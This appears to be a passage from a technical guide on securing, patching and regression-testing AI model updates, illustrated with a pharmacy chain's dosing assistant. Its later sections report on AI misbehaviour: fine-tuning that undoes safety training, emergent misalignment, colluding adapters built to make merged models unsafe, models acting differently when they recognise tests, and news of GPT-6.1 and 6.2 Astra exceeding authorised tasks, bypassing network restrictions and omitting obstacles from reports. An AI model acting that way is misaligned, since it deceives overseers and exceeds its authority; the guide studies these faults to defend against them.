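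Adoption of model signing is at an early stage. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing software. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that two model distributors, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting it. IBM signs its Granite models, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing tools. The protection depends on people checking the signatures. OpenSSF recommends checking them when a model reaches a distribution site and when someone deploys it or builds another model from it.

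This kind of signature doesn't show whether a model is current. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add the model version to the format, among other details. Release 40 would pass the check indefinitely, so the chain should distribute its signed models through a system like The Update Framework, which adds version numbers and expiry dates.

### Genuine parts in an unapproved combination

Suppose the chain signs each part of a release separately. The new weights in release 42 give doses of liquid medicine in millilitres, because parents find them easier to measure. The classifier from release 41 looks for a number of milligrams and compares it with the limit in the database, so the safety team writes a new classifier that converts millilitres to milligrams first. On one server the new weights arrive, but the new classifier fails to download and the old one stays in place.

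The server finds both signatures valid, but the new training has only made the dosage fault rarer. The assistant again mistakes pounds for kilograms and recommends 22 millilitres of a syrup for a child who should get 10. The old classifier lets this through because the answer doesn't mention milligrams.

One team approved the weights and another approved each classifier, but nobody approved or tested this combination of weights and classifier. If a release has six parts and each part has three versions, a server could assemble 3⁶, or 729, systems from genuine files, and only three of them would be actual releases.

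The snapshot in The Update Framework doesn't prevent this by itself. It ensures that the client gets lists that were all current at the same time, but one list may legitimately offer both classifiers if some shops still run release 41. The chain needs a single signed manifest with the hashes of all six parts of the release. The server can download the parts into a spare area, compare them with the manifest, and switch over only if every part matches. Here it would find the wrong classifier and stay on release 41.

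The draft SUIT file format has a similar rule. In *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*, Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) recommend that a device with components that depend on each other check that a single update specifies all of them.

The chain also has to decide who signs the manifest. Requiring two signatures is not enough if both can come from the team that trained the weights. RFC 9124 allows a device to require signatures from parties with different rights, such as one that writes the firmware and another that judges whether it is fit for use. The chain could require one signature from the engineers and one from the pharmacists.

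A manifest can't contain the hash of a part that runs on someone else's computers. If the chain rents its classifier from another company as an online service, the manifest can record only the service's name and version, and the chain has to trust the company not to change the classifier while keeping both the same.

### What a signature does not prove

A signature on the manifest does not show that the training data were clean. The manifest may include a dataset's hash, but the hash only identifies the data, whether or not someone has planted harmful examples in it. Listing the dataset beside the weights also does not prove that the signer trained the weights on it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a group that sets standards for tracing the origin of digital content, describes attacks that hide a malicious payload in a model's less important layers.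 Signatures help to detect such a change if the attacker makes it after signing, but the maker will sign a payload inserted earlier as part of the model.

A signature is not evidence that the model is safe, either. Release 42 would have a valid one despite its answers about overdoses.

The signer's build process may also be compromised. Moran and colleagues describe malware on a developer's computer that inserts code into the firmware before the manifest is created. Many companies keep their signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key, but a compromised server can still send the module a false manifest to sign. For high-risk deployments, Moran and colleagues recommend preparing manifests on a computer with no network connection. The Uptane standard excludes attacks on the build process from its scope and suggests combining it with other tools.

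A second team can sometimes check ordinary software by compiling the same source code and comparing the hashes, but this is rarely practical for a large model. Repeating the training costs too much, and small differences in the order of parallel calculations usually change the weights slightly, so the hashes would not match.

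## Checking an incremental patch before it is applied

Most updates change only part of what a machine has installed, so makers often send a delta, a file that holds just the difference between two versions. The machine combines the delta with its installed copy to build the new version. If the pharmacy chain has 300 servers, sending each one a full 140-gigabyte model means moving 42 terabytes, even when the new weights differ only slightly from the old ones.

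Chromium's *update_engine*, the manual for the program that updates ChromeOS devices, explains how to build a delta. A tool compares the old and new systems block by block. It lists the unchanged blocks, which the device can copy from its own disk, and adds compressed copies of new files. For each changed file, it stores only the differences. This works because the devices' system partitions are read-only, so Google can assume that every device's copy matches the original bit for bit. If a device's copy differed, the same delta would produce a different system from the one intended.

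### Five steps in a fixed order

A machine can install a delta safely by doing the following:

1. Authenticate the delta, by checking the signature on its manifest and comparing the delta's hash with the one listed there.
2. Hash the installed copy and compare the result with the base hash in the manifest.
3. Build the new version in a spare area, without changing the installed copy.
4. Hash the new version and compare the result with the final hash in the manifest.
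5. Switch to the new version.

If a machine doesn't check a delta's signature, anyone who controls its connection can send it a delta of their own. Checking too late is also dangerous. Android devices can apply an update piece by piece while it downloads. At one time, they checked the hash of the whole delta only after applying the last piece. The Android Open Source Project's *Validate payload data for each operation* notes that malicious data could have exploited a bug in the patching code before the device reached that check. The project's engineers therefore made devices check each piece against a hash in the signed manifest before using it.

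Without the base hash, a device whose disk has changed slightly could build a corrupted system. Android's update format, defined in the Android Open Source Project's *update metadata.proto* (2010), can also include a hash of the old data that a single operation needs. The updater must then verify that data before applying the operation. According to Chromium, ChromeOS downloads the full version if a delta fails several times because the installed copy has changed. A maker who offers deltas must therefore also offer full versions.

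The final hash, computed on the patched system, catches bad disk writes and bugs in the patching program. The delta's own hash can't replace it, because it covers only the delta. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (Moran et al., 2021), an early draft of the IETF's standard for small devices, lets makers put the expected hash of the processed result in the manifest. This check would also reveal that the patch was applied to the wrong base, but only after the machine had finished patching. If the machine switches to the new release before checking the hash, its next restart may load a damaged release.

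Even in the right order, the steps leave a gap between the last check and the first use. The IETF's *RFC 9124* describes an attacker who replaces the firmware during this gap and recommends verifying the firmware again at startup. The model server's loader already does this by hashing every file each time it starts.

### Interrupted installations

An interruption does the most harm when a device patches its only copy of the model. If the power fails halfway through, the storage holds a mixture of old and new blocks. The mixture matches neither the base hash nor the final hash, so the device can't verify it or apply the delta to it again.

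Code by the Android Open Source Project (2008) for patching a partition in place can recover from a power cut because it saves the old contents elsewhere before overwriting anything. When the device runs the patch again, it first compares the partition's hash with the new version's, in case the patch had already finished, and then with the old version's. If neither matches, it checks the saved copy and starts again from there.

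The code builds the new version in memory and writes it only if the hash is right. It then clears the cache, so that it doesn't read a copy in memory, and reads the partition back to confirm that the write succeeded. It deletes the saved copy last.

A device with two slots avoids this danger because the updater does not modify the running copy. The ChromeOS updater also records its progress periodically, so it can resume an interrupted update.

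An Android A/B update writes the new version to the unused slot, which may hold the previous version. According to the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*, the updater marks that slot as unbootable before it begins to write. The device then has only one working copy until the new version is complete. A model server should therefore build a new release in an area separate from both the current release and the fallback.

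### Adapters and compressed weight deltas

A low-rank adapter works as a delta for a model. It changes a table of weights W into

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. An adapter of rank 16 for it holds 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8 percent as many. In the experiments reported in *SafeMERGE* (2025), which presents a method for keeping fine-tuned models safe, the adapters held about 0.5 to 1 percent as many numbers as the full models. At that ratio, an adapter for the 140-gigabyte model would be 0.7 to 1.4 gigabytes.

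A full fine-tune can change the weights in ways that no rank-16 adapter can reproduce. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a delta with as many numbers as the model itself, so the delta saves no space until it is compressed. It compresses well because the differences are usually small. *ZipLLM* (2025) compared three fine-tunes of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the original and found that the differences clustered around zero.

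One method compresses an update by storing one bit per weight for whether it went up or down. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) adds a scale for each row or column, which sets how far its weights move. Suppose three weights in a row changed by +0.001, −0.002 and +0.003, and the row's scale is 0.002. The compressed update changes them by +0.002, −0.002 and +0.002, so the first and third are each off by 0.001. The paper reports that separate scales improve the approximation with negligible overhead.

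The table compares the options for one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, with two bytes per number and one scale per row.

| Update | Contents | Size | Share of the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights in full | 16,777,216 numbers | 33.6 MB | 100% |
| Uncompressed delta | 16,777,216 numbers | 33.6 MB | 100% |
| One-bit delta | 16,777,216 signs and 4,096 scales | 2.1 MB | 6.3% |
| Adapter of rank 16 | 131,072 numbers | 0.26 MB | 0.8% |

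Other methods reach similar sizes. According to *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images* (2025), the earlier methods BitDelta and Delta-CoMe also use about one bit per weight, a sixteenth the size of a 16-bit delta. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) drops some of the changes altogether (pruning) and stores the rest as less precise numbers.

Small deltas could also help an operator keep many old releases on disk. *D-QRELO* (2026) gives the storage for one original model of size M and K compressed fine-tunes as (1 + ρK) × M, where ρ is the compressed size of a delta as a fraction of M. With ρ = 1/16, the 140-gigabyte model and ten fine-tunes take 227.5 gigabytes, compared with 1,400 for the ten fine-tunes uncompressed.

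However, all these methods lose information, so the rebuilt model only approximates the fine-tune. Its hash is different, and its answers may be too. Even if it scores as well on average, it may have lost a correction that matters in only a few conversations. The chain would therefore have to rebuild the model from the compressed delta, run its safety tests on the rebuilt model, and put that model's hash in the manifest. A lossless delta avoids this problem by recording exactly which bits changed, but it takes more space.

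### A delta on the wrong weights

The IETF considers it unlikely that a valid delta applied to the wrong firmware would produce a system that works but has a security flaw. The result would probably be scrambled code that crashes. AI models don't have this protection, because software can add a weight delta to any table of weights with the same shape, and the resulting file will still load.

Suppose the chain sends the weights of release 42 as a delta Δ against the weights W that releases 40 and 41 share. On one server, an engineer has merged release 41's dosage adapter, BA, into W to make answers faster. Adding the delta there gives W + BA + Δ instead of W + Δ. Release 42's training already included the dosage correction, so this server applies it twice. Its model may then treat a child's weight of 20 kilograms as 20 pounds and recommend about 91 milligrams of a medicine instead of 200.

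The server would still answer fluently and pass the start-up check. The version number wouldn't reveal the problem if the engineer left it unchanged when merging the adapter. Checking the base hash would catch the problem before the server applied the delta.

A delta applied to an unrelated model by mistake is probably easier to notice. *ZipLLM* also compared models from the Mistral 7B family with Llama 3.1 8B. The two have almost the same structure, but their weights differ far more than those of a fine-tune and its original. A delta made for one would probably turn the other's answers into nonsense, which even a simple test would catch.

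### Removing a merged patch

Rounding can prevent an operator from undoing a merged adapter by subtracting BA. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring values in this format are 0.00390625 apart between 0.5 and 1, and twice as far apart between 1 and 2.

Suppose a patch adds about 0.006012 to a weight of 0.99609375. The exact sum is about 1.002106, and the nearest available value is 1, so the software stores 1. Subtracting 0.006012 then gives about 0.993988, which rounds to 0.9921875, one step below the original weight.

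An error of this size in one weight will rarely matter. But many weights may have such errors, and nobody has tested the resulting model. Its hash also differs from the original's, so it will fail the base check for the next delta.

Merging can also erase part of a patch. Adding 0.001 to the same weight gives 0.99709375, which rounds back to 0.99609375. The merged model may therefore behave differently from the unmerged one that the pharmacists tested. Storing the merged weights in 32 bits makes the rounding errors much smaller, but it takes twice the space, and undoing the merge still may not restore the original weights exactly.

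The chain should keep the original weights file or leave the adapter unmerged. An unmerged rank-16 adapter adds about 0.8 percent to the multiplications for the table in the example, although the added delay can be larger in practice. If the chain needs the speed, it can merge the adapter once, test the result and send every server the same file. Servers that merge the adapter themselves may produce files with different hashes, because different hardware can round the product BA differently.

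### Two approved patches together

Suppose the engineers train two more adapters, one for a friendlier tone and one for shorter answers. The pharmacists test each adapter separately and approve both, but the two may still be unsafe when combined.

As a much simplified example, suppose the assistant tells a customer to call for emergency help whenever an internal score for overdose risk is at least 1. One question has a score of 1.5, and each adapter lowers it by 0.3. With either adapter alone, the score is 1.2 and the customer still gets this advice, but with both, the score falls to 0.9 and the customer doesn't get it. In a real model, the effects may not simply add up, because each layer responds to changes in the layers before it.

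*Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that this can happen with real adapters, which are harmless separately but make a model unsafe when merged, without any special wording in the prompt. The attack is deliberate, so it doesn't show how often honestly made adapters interfere with each other. The paper also cites work from 2024 in which merging weakened a model's safety behaviour. Testing adapters one at a time would miss both problems.

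Combining adapters can also make a model safer. *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) tested this on Llama-2-chat-7B with an adapter that made it give harmful answers. Adding a safety adapter greatly reduced or eliminated the harmful answers in every category tested. The paper also tried different weightings of the two adapters and measured how often the model correctly answered questions that only looked harmful. *SafeMERGE* merges only the adapter layers that appear harmful with the matching layers of a safe model, and compares three ways of merging them.

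An approval therefore has to cover the weighting and the merging method as well as the list of adapters. In bfloat16 it also has to cover the order in which the adapters are merged, because rounding after each step can change the result. For example, starting from 0.99609375, adding 0.006012 and then subtracting 0.003 gives 0.99609375, but subtracting first gives 1.

Ten adapters can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, so the chain can't test them all in advance. It can treat each combination to be deployed as a new release, with its own manifest, tests and approval.

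### The Alignment Flywheel's release rule

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, propose a release rule that includes test results. In their design, a separate checker called the Safety Oracle scores each action a model proposes. An enforcement layer uses the scores to allow the action, block it or send it to a reviewer. When somebody finds a fault, engineers can often patch the checker instead of changing the model's weights.

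An operator may deploy a patch only if its signature is valid, the required test evidence is present, and its parent version, the one it was built from, fits the allowed upgrade path. If two teams both start from version 7 and the first team's patch becomes version 8, the second team's patch still has version 7 as its parent. If the upgrade path allows only patches to the current version, the second team has to rebuild its patch on version 8 and test the two changes together.

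The chain would need to make this rule stricter to use it for weights. A parent version is only a label, so checking it would not reveal the server with the merged dosage adapter, whereas checking a base hash would. The rule also requires test evidence to be present, but a server can't check whether the tests were adequate. The chain would have to specify which tests a patch must pass and link their results to the hash of the patched model.

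Malomgré and Simoens tested the design in two controlled demonstrations, but not in deployment. In one, they patched a learned checker that scored points in a three-dimensional space. On a grid of 8,000 cells, the checker gave high scores wrongly to 4,927 cells and correctly to 783. Each correction lowered the scores around one point, so it could also lower the scores of good cells nearby.

The planning program let each good cell's score fall by at most 0.10, whether from a single correction or from all the corrections in a batch combined. Two corrections that each lowered the same cell's score by 0.055 would pass separately but exceed the limit together, so the program would shrink or reject the second. After 12 batches, no faulty cells remained and all 783 good cells still scored above the required minimum. Because the program added up reductions only within each batch, the evidence that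 the batches were safe together comes from that final count, which covers only the points on the grid.

The other demonstration used 15 fixed cases from a simulated patient portal. At first, the system sent nine of them to a reviewer. After two patches it sent none, allowing nine and blocking six. Because the researchers measured the improvement on the same cases that had prompted the patches, the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle new questions from patients. Malomgré and Simoens say they tested whether the process runs, and they do not claim that the checker is medically adequate.

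The demonstrations also provide little evidence about protection against forged patches. The signature field in the paper's sample patch contains only the words "regression-verified", which is not a cryptographic signature.

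## Testing a fine-tune or safety patch before release

The pharmacy chain still has to decide which tests an update must pass. Suppose its engineers have patched release 42 to stop it from reassuring customers who describe signs of an overdose. The patched release is a candidate until the chain approves it. It may answer the questions the pharmacists tried well but others badly, including some that it answered correctly before the patch.

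### How fine-tuning weakens safety

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo part of that training even if the new data are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. Afterward, 85.70 percent of the harmful test requests succeeded in one version of the experiment and 59.60 percent in another. *HyperSafe* (2026) measured much lower rates of harmful responses, 19 to 31 percent, in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Because these results vary so much, a company can't predict how its own fine-tune will behave without testing it.

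Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can also make it behave badly on many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team that discovered it in 2025 trained models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models trained on the insecure code without that framing gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

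Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), earlier work found it in models of many families and sizes, even with a rank-1 adapter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. The studies used different models, data and measures, so one study's failure to find the effect in a small model is weak evidence that a new fine-tune won't show it.

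*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models learn their new task before they become misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 percent of task performance. The chain should therefore save several checkpoints during a fine-tune and test each one for safety. Customers who fine-tune through a maker's service often can't access intermediate checkpoints. For them, smaller training steps removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of task performance.

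Another way to prevent the effect is to change the model's internal activity during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in that activity that are present before fine-tuning and linked to a misaligned persona. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

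Testers can't tell from a single misalignment rate what kind of harm to expect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a matching harmless one. Almost any fine-tune changes a model somewhat, and the harmless set shows how much of that change is unrelated to the harmful content.

### Four kinds of safety patch

The table compares four ways to make a safety patch. Its times exclude testing.

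| Patch | Time to make | Reach | Side effects | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Minutes to days | Can correct answers to questions in many wordings | May change unrelated answers | Restore the saved weights, or detach an unmerged adapter |
| Weight edit | Minutes to hours | Similar, if the edit changes the right weights | May change unrelated answers | Restore the saved weights |
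| System prompt | Minutes | Every conversation, but the model may not follow it | May change the tone, length or quality of other answers | Delete the line |
| Classifier | Minutes if one exists, longer to train one | Only the questions or answers it screens | Blocks some harmless requests and adds delay | Switch it off |

Removing any of them also brings back the danger it was meant to stop.

Further training can restore refusals with very little data. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that a single safety example fully restored safety in five models without making them less useful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten examples reversed the damage from fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the success rate of harmful requests from 85.70 to 34.85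 percent in one version and from 59.60 to 2.12 percent in the other. A fixed phrase can't teach a model about safety, so the fine-tuned model must have kept much of its earlier safety training.

These results concern requests that a model should refuse, but the pharmacy's assistant should answer a question about an overdose correctly, so restoring refusals may not help. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared methods of further training on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and found that some only partly restored safety. Its results also suggest that retraining a model whose safeguards are already strong may weaken them.

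Weight edits can be quick. *LSSF* (2026) isolates a small set of changes that carry a model's safety training, blends them back into the fine-tuned weights, and reports minimal loss of task performance on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Q-realign* (2026) repairs a model during quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory. Repairing a model with 7 billion weights took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The chain would have to test the resulting model again, as with a compressed delta.

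A line in the system prompt is the quickest patch to write, but even an ordinary instruction can do harm, as one limiting the length of Claude Code's answers did.

*HyperSafe* builds a small classifier for a particular fine-tuned model without changing the model's weights. The classifier refuses harmful questions and passes the rest to the model. It cut harmful responses to below 1 percent on every model tested, while task accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the original on average. However, it checks only the question, so it would let through a parent's harmless question about a child's dose even if the assistant then confused pounds with kilograms. The classifier in release 41 reads the answer and could catch that error.

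Operators often combine patches because each one lets some unsafe requests through. OpenAI trains its models to refuse forbidden requests, runs classifiers, and later analyzes suspicious accounts. In its tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account analysis are meant to catch the remaining 8.5 percent.

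A patch needs tests on the questions that triggered the fault, on new wordings of those questions, and on harmless questions that resemble them. Without the harmless questions, an assistant that refused every question about children's medicines would pass a test on dangerous doses.

### Counting regressions

Suppose the chain puts the same 1,000 questions to release 41 and to the candidate. Release 41 answers 900 correctly and the candidate answers 920. The average has improved by two percentage points, but the individual answers might look like this:

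| | Candidate correct | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release 41 correct | 860 | 40 |
| Release 41 wrong | 60 | 40 |

The candidate correctly answers 60 questions that the old release got wrong, but it fails 40 that the old release got right, which are called regressions. An update with 20 new successes and no regressions would have the same average and be much safer.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted regressions in real updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K of school arithmetic problems, and MATH of harder competition problems.

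| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MATH | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The models had to answer MMLU-Pro without writing out their reasoning, and Qwen2.5 got only 1,245 of 3,000 questions right. On that test, answers the old model gave with low confidence were more likely to be lost. The link was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming, so engineers can't find the regressions by checking only the questions the old model answered with low confidence.

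Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in the best of three examples but lowered it by 0.3 points in another, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so an operator will probably see smaller gains.

A regression can start outside the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced the search program that finds passages for a model to read before it answers. One replacement, BGE, missed the relevant passages for 143 questions that the old program had handled. The model had already been answering 119 of these incorrectly, and with BGE it got the other 24 wrong too. The chain should therefore count regressions in the assistant's final answers, and repeat the count whenever the medicines database or its search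 changes.

### Paired testing and random answers

Giving both releases the same questions is called paired testing. It reveals the regressions, and it also measures the change in the average more precisely, because hard questions are equally hard for both releases. With n questions, b new successes and c new failures, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For 1,000 questions with 60 new successes and 40 new failures, the standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, so the 95 percent interval for the improvement runs from just above zero to about 4 points. If each release had been tested on its own random set of 1,000 questions, the interval would have run from −0.5 to 4.5 points, which would not have ruled out the candidate being worse.

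Models usually choose their words partly at random, which produces false regressions. If a release answers each question correctly nine times out of ten and the chain tests it twice, the second run will show, on average, 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90 "new failures" and 90 "new successes", although nothing has changed. Sheng and Lu avoided this by making the models always pick the most probable next word. Customers don't get the assistant in that mode, so the chain should instead rerun each question that seems to have regressed, perhaps 20 times on each release. If release 41 answers a question correctly 20 times and the candidate only 12 times, the regression is almost certainly real.

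### Weighing severe failures

Suppose 37 of the 40 new failures are clumsy explanations and three are dangerous doses, while all 60 new successes are clearer explanations. If each clumsy or clearer explanation counts as 1 and each dangerous dose counts as w, the failures total 37 + 3w and the successes total 60. The candidate then counts as an improvement if w is below about 7.7, so staff who choose w after seeing the results can get the verdict they want.

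Even with a weight fixed in advance, enough small improvements can offset a poisoned child. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends separate limits for rare catastrophic events, because an average can hide them. Its proposed rule accepts an update only if the update improves at least one main goal by a worthwhile amount, reduces no protected ability by more than a stated margin, and passes every mandatory check. The chain could add a mandatory check that no dangerous dose recurs when the question is repeated.

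Comparing each release only with the one before it lets small losses build up. If each update may lower the score on overdose questions by one point, ten updates may lower it by ten. Lonkar therefore compares each release's protected abilities with those of the same reference release. When the reference becomes outdated, the operator tests the new reference directly against the old one and adds any permitted loss to the total. If each update may score up to one point below the current reference, and each of two reference changes may lose up to half a point, the current release could be at most two points below the original reference. This limit holds only while the test and the mix of questions stay the same.

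### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the pharmacists ask the candidate 3,000 overdose questions and it answers all of them safely. If it fails each question with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1 percent. At a million similar conversations a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

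Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate of this bound. It takes about three million clean trials to show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is at most one in a million conversations. If one of the 3,000 answers is dangerous, the bound rises to about 0.16 percent.

The calculation assumes independent trials. If the pharmacists write 30 questions and a program rewords each one 100 times, the 3,000 prompts may give little more information than the original 30. In the worst case, where the wording makes no difference, the bound is 9.5 percent.

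Testing the dangerous subject separately makes better use of the same effort. If one conversation in 500 concerns an overdose, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about six overdose conversations. If the test instead uses 3,000 varied overdose questions, the 0.1 percent bound applies to overdose questions alone. A million conversations a day would include about 2,000 of these, so the bound would allow about two dangerous answers a day.

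### Why test questions differ from real ones

The bound also assumes that test questions resemble the ones customers will ask, and they rarely do. A pharmacist writing a test question usually includes the medicine, the child's weight and the unit, while a worried parent may misspell the medicine, ask about two children at once and mention the weight five messages later. People also write tests for faults they have already thought of, which is partly why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

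The choice of test questions can greatly change the measured rate of misalignment, which was 20 percent on one set of questions and 6 percent on another in the emergent misalignment experiment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning varies across test questions. By examining the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, they could partly predict which questions would reveal misalignment afterward.

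If engineers change a candidate model because it failed a test question, its next answer to that question is no longer independent evidence. Lonkar's rule is to freeze the candidate first and then test it on fresh questions. Any later change to the candidate requires new questions.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence of good behaviour with customers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

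Real conversations make better test material, as long as the operator protects people's privacy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation that uses the company's internal traffic from Codex, its programming assistant, to forecast misbehaviour. The pharmacy could replay last month's questions in the same way. But a customer's second message responded to release 41's answer, so the replay becomes unrealistic once the candidate answers differently. Only live use removes this problem, which is one reason to release updates in stages.

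### When the grader is biased

Grading thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so the engineers may use another AI model as the grader. That model may give extra marks for a warm tone. In a paired test, the extra marks cancel out if both releases are equally warm, but a warmer candidate may score higher than the current release even though its advice is worse.

Lonkar simulated this problem for AI agents that propose changes to themselves. Each setting had 3,000 campaigns of ten proposed updates, and every update had an even chance of being harmful. On a scale where the largest possible change is 1, good updates raised the main score by 0.25 and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. To pass, an update had to show a gain of at least 0.05 after an allowance for sampling error. It also had to show that a protected ability had not fallen by more than 0.20, though that ability never actually changed.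 The grader overstated the gain on the main score by 0, 0.10 or 0.25.

With a bias of 0.25, the uncorrected rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, because harmful updates appeared to gain 0.15, well above the threshold. About three campaigns would be expected to contain no harmful update (3,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 2.9), so the rule probably failed in almost every campaign where it could. With a bias of 0.10, it accepted no harmful updates, because they appeared to change nothing.

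The corrected rule has a more reliable grader, such as a panel of pharmacists, score a separate sample of answers from both releases. The difference between the two graders gives an estimate of the bias. The rule then subtracts a cautious version of that estimate:

proven gain = measured gain − sampling allowance − (estimated bias + its own allowance)

With 20,000 questions in each sample, the allowances for the first update in a campaign are about 0.02 and 0.04. A harmful update with a bias of 0.25 has a typical proven gain of 0.15 − 0.02 − (0.25 + 0.04) = −0.16, so the rule rejects it. For a good update, the gain is 0.50 − 0.02 − 0.29 = 0.19, and the rule accepts it. The corrected rule accepted no harmful update in any of these settings. It accepted every good update when each sample had at least 20,000 questions, but only 53 to 76 percent of them when each had 5,000.

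The correction works only if the sample used to estimate the bias resembles the main test. In another simulation, the bias was 0.25 in the main test but only 0.05 in the calibration sample. Harmful updates still appeared to gain 0.10 after the correction, and the rule accepted at least one harmful update in each of the 3,000 campaigns. The pharmacy could make this mistake by having its pharmacists check only short, simple answers, where tone hardly affects the grade.

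Lonkar tested the rule on simulated numbers, not on a working AI system, and chose good and harmful updates that were easy to tell apart. The method also requires large samples. In one planning example, the first update needs 16,913 questions for the main comparison and 67,651 for calibration, for each ability tested. At one minute per question, grading the calibration sample would take the pharmacists over 1,100 hours. The formulas are deliberately cautious, and other statistical methods may need fewer questions, but a small hand-graded sample will not reveal a small bias.

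### GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor

In September 2026, OpenAI had to judge GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in some ways and worse in others. It had planned to release the new model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse in two evaluations: one tested whether it stayed within the task the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. OpenAI cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement published by Vanguard that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two areas.

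Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes carried on without asking permission, and it used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. The improvement and the fault may be related, since a model trained to push past obstacles may treat a lack of permission as another one. A test that measured only task completion would have favoured the new model.

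Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the model's faults and reward the correct behaviour in further training, while keeping the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI was also investigating a different model that had got around network restrictions during training.

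OpenAI had earlier released GPT-5.6 even though its system card says the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Jain's statement gave no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed further or OpenAI had become stricter. GPT-6 Astra was also a doubtful baseline. Mint reported that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. A successor that only matched GPT-6 Astra would have had the same fault.

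OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the model refuses.

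## What a trusted fallback checkpoint must guarantee

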